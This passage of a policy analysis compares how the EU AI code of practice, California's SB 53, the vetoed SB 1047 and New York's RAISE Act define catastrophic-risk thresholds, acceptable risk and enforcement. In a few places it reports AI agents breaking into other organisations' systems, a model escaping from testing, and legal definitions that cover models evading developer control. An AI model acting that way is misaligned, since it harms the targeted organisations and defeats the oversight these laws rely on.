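Drafts from that period used language closer to what was agreed in Seoul. Lexis+, a legal information service, described a draft from before May 2025 in which companies would separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. A template that METR based on the third draft defines an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" as a level at which risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Its example for cyberattacks is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously, so even the "unacceptable" tier was a capability threshold.

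Unlike the earlier drafts, the final version doesn't require a company to label any tier unacceptable. The company only has to define tiers and explain how it uses them to decide what is acceptable. It could therefore write a series of tiers, each acceptable with somewhat better safeguards than the last, and never identify a point at which it would stop. This seems like a small loss, because labeling a tier "unacceptable without adequate safeguards" wouldn't have achieved much without a definition of adequate safeguards.

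### Who chooses the level, and who signed

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is due. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar argument, describing the tiers as a form of advance commitment.

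The commitment can come late, however. A company may finalise its first framework as little as two weeks before it puts the model on the market, by which time it probably has most of its test results. It can also revise the framework later, including its thresholds, but it must record what it changed and why, which makes quiet changes harder.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives documents that the public sees only in summary. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of finalising them. Before releasing a model, they also send it a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what margin they used, and what would invalidate the justification.

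In principle, the AI Office could reject a company's reasoning. A company that accepted a 10% annual chance of a thousand deaths would have trouble justifying that risk as appropriate. In less extreme cases, the AI Office would have to argue about the quality of the justification, because it has no official figure to compare with the company's. A series of such arguments, most of them confidential, might eventually establish the level of acceptable risk in Europe.

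*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code as of 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI's framework of June 2026, with acceptance criteria, risk tiers and a safety margin, closely follows that chapter's wording.

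Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the EU's safety chapter. Mistral stands out among them because METR's late-2025 list included no Seoul framework from it. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office a framework, though the full text may never be made public. None of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments has signed the chapter.

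Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show this in some other way. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. One clear advantage of declining is that Meta hasn't promised to use the code's test for whether to stop.

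### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

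The AI Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The experts who led the code's drafting had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone.

The first enforcement step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. (It dates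 the requests to 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on the 26th.)

Under *Article 91*, the power the European Commission used, a company must supply the requested information and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that gives the AI Office a misleading account of how it judged a risk acceptable could therefore be fined for that account, even if the judgement was sound.

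In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It also reported that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

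If the official is right, the duty to stop development is weaker than it appears in the code. A signatory has promised not to develop a model whose risk is unacceptable, but the Commission may be unable to enforce the law behind that promise until the model goes on sale or escapes. Enforcement could then come too late for loss of control, because the threshold should prevent the escape itself.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said information requests were the usual first step and investigations were possible. The October reports of an "investigation" therefore probably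 referred to information requests, not a formal procedure.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The last question is the most relevant to thresholds because the answers could show whether an incident made a company reconsider how much risk it accepts. The Commission hasn't said publicly that any company's limit is too loose.

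Uuk also reports an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urged the EU to go beyond information requests, up to removing models from the market and issuing fines. They objected that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those claims. Verification would help with test results and compute, but less with acceptance criteria, since an inspector can confirm that a company applied its criteria correctly without learning whether they were strict enough.

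### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. According to BillTrack50's summary, the main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

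SB 53 is built around a definition of "catastrophic risk", which a California Assembly committee set out in its analysis of the bill. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

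- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both one of these behaviours and the deaths or damage, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as alternatives. A model that escapes its developer's control is a catastrophic risk under the statute only if it creates a material risk of harm on the required scale.

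The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. This makes California's baseline similar to the Berkeley team's, so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a competitor's model would give it too.

### What "material" means

SB 53 uses the word "material" to describe the level of risk it covers, without defining it or giving a probability. A risk of 1 in 10 a year is presumably material and a risk of 1 in 10 billion presumably isn't, but the law doesn't indicate where between them the boundary lies. It also uses "materially" to describe the model's contribution to the harm. That is a separate question from how likely the harm is, since a model could play a large part in an attack that is very unlikely.

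American law offers some guidance on the word "material". In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court weighed an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude to decide whether it was material. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a 1% chance of mass death would very likely count as material, and a much smaller chance might too. But a court wouldn't have to apply a test from securities law.

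Legislators often choose words like "reasonable" and "material" deliberately and let courts work out what they mean case by case. This works well for car accidents, which give courts thousands of cases, but poorly for catastrophes, which are so rare that a court may have its first chance to interpret such a word only after one has happened.

Harm figures without a probability can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one model is certain to contribute each year to an incident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1% chance each year of contributing to one that kills 60. Expected deaths are 40 a year for the first and 0.6 for the second, but only the second can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Legislators may have good reasons to focus on large single events, which ordinary liability law handles badly, but a number of deaths, however precise, doesn't measure risk on its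 own.

The California Assembly also analysed an earlier version of the bill, which set the figure at more than 100 people instead of more than 50. Lowering the figure extended the law to smaller disasters. Neither version gives a minimum probability, so there is no way to calculate how much stricter the threshold became.

### The duty to publish thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe the company's mitigations and how the company reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services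 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

These are capability thresholds by definition, and "could" again sets no minimum probability. A company also only has to describe how it defines them. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's thresholds for weapons easily fit the definition.

The main innovation of California's SB 53 is to make a large developer's own framework legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer doesn't follow it, whereas nobody could penalise a company for ignoring its Seoul commitments. The penalty is small for companies with revenues in the billions, though they might lose more from the publicity.

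However, a legally enforceable promise gives a company a reason to promise less. If its framework says it will halt development at a certain level, continuing past that level is a violation, whereas almost anything complies with a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Several companies weakened their pledges in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and there is no direct evidence that the law played a part, but the changes are consistent with the incentive to promise less.

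### The bans that did not become law

In 2024 California's legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes committed by a largely unsupervised model.

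SB 1047's dollar figure was half of SB 53's, and it put no number on "mass casualties", whereas SB 53 does. More importantly, SB 1047 would have required developers to hold back a model if they judged its risk unreasonable, which SB 53 does not. Neither "unreasonable" in SB 1047 nor "material" in SB 53 specifies a probability. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

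The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the bill's standard of liability was narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, this standard would exclude nearly every risk in this field, even a 10% chance of catastrophe.

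Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and they did so in 2026. The ban on deployment, the only part of the act that could have made a threshold binding, appears not to have survived. The amended law largely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

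The bills also differ on audits. The earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits of developers' safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The final law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. Illinois's SB 315 covers both audits and thresholds. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but has no basis for objecting that the company's thresholds are too high unless the law also sets a limit on risk.

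### One model under both laws

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and estimates a 1% chance each year that the model will contribute to a biological attack that kills 60 people and injures nobody else. Even if the developer could make such an estimate reliably, each text would settle only some questions about the model and leave the rest to the developer.

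| Question | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Yes, as it is above 10^25 operations | Yes, as it is above 10^26 and the developer's revenue is above $500 million |
| Is the harm large enough to count? | No figure, but signatories must always assess biological weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help, because 60 is more than 50 |
| Is 1% a year too high? | The company decides and justifies its answer to the AI Office | The company judges whether it is "material" |
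| Must the company stop? | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | Only if its own framework says so |

Under the EU code, whether a company can release a model depends on the company's own risk criteria. For example, two signatories with the same model might both estimate its risk at 1% a year and double that to 2% as a safety margin. If the first accepts no more than 0.5% a year, it has to add safeguards before release. Safeguards that block 90% of the risk would lower the estimate to 0.1%, or 0.2% with the margin, and the company could then release the model. If the second accepts up to 3% a year, it can release the model without further safeguards.

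Both companies have followed the same procedure, although the second exposes the public to ten times the risk. Each would also have to express its limit as a capability, such as a model that can guide a novice through every step of an attack. The AI Office might reject the second company's justification. It could reasonably object that the company accepts a 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths, while ONR's draft treats a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more. The company could correctly answer that nothing in the Act or the code ties AI to nuclear limits.

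In California, a court that applied the investors' test would probably call the 1% risk material, and the developer's framework would then have to cover it. But if the developer states in its framework that it weighs risks against benefits before a release, and then does so, it can release the model in either version. SB 53 would mainly help outsiders by letting them read the framework and complain about it.

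Neither the earlier draft of SB 53 nor the RAISE Act's original ban would have covered the model, because 60 deaths is below their threshold of 100. SB 1047 would have blocked the release if 60 deaths counted as "mass casualties" and a 1% risk counted as "unreasonable", but prosecutors and the company could have argued about both.

### The four-part test

| | Size of harm | Numerical probability | Period and unit | Decision |
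|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No figure | None; an estimate can be in words | The unit is a model; no period | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | None; "foreseeable and material" | A single incident involving a frontier model; no period | Publish a framework and follow it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | None; "unreasonable" | The unit is a model; no period | No release |
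| RAISE Act (2025 text) | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | None; "unreasonable" | The unit is a model; no period | No deployment |

None of the four texts sets a complete risk threshold, because they all lack a probability and a period. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act came closest, because each described a harm and attached a ban to it. Of the laws now in force, California's gives figures for the harm and Europe's imposes a duty not to proceed. A company that operates in both places could combine these into a single limit by adding a probability per year, and neither text prevents it from doing so.

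The Commission could also supply a number without legislators having to change the Act. The code lets companies include risk estimates in their tiers. A revised version could require these estimates, or give a yearly probability above which the AI Office would expect an unusually strong justification. The experts who led the drafting recommended a review about every two years, so the first would be due in mid-2027. By then the AI Office should have confidential reports in which companies explain why their risks are acceptable. It could at least publish the range of probabilities they rely on, if they give any.
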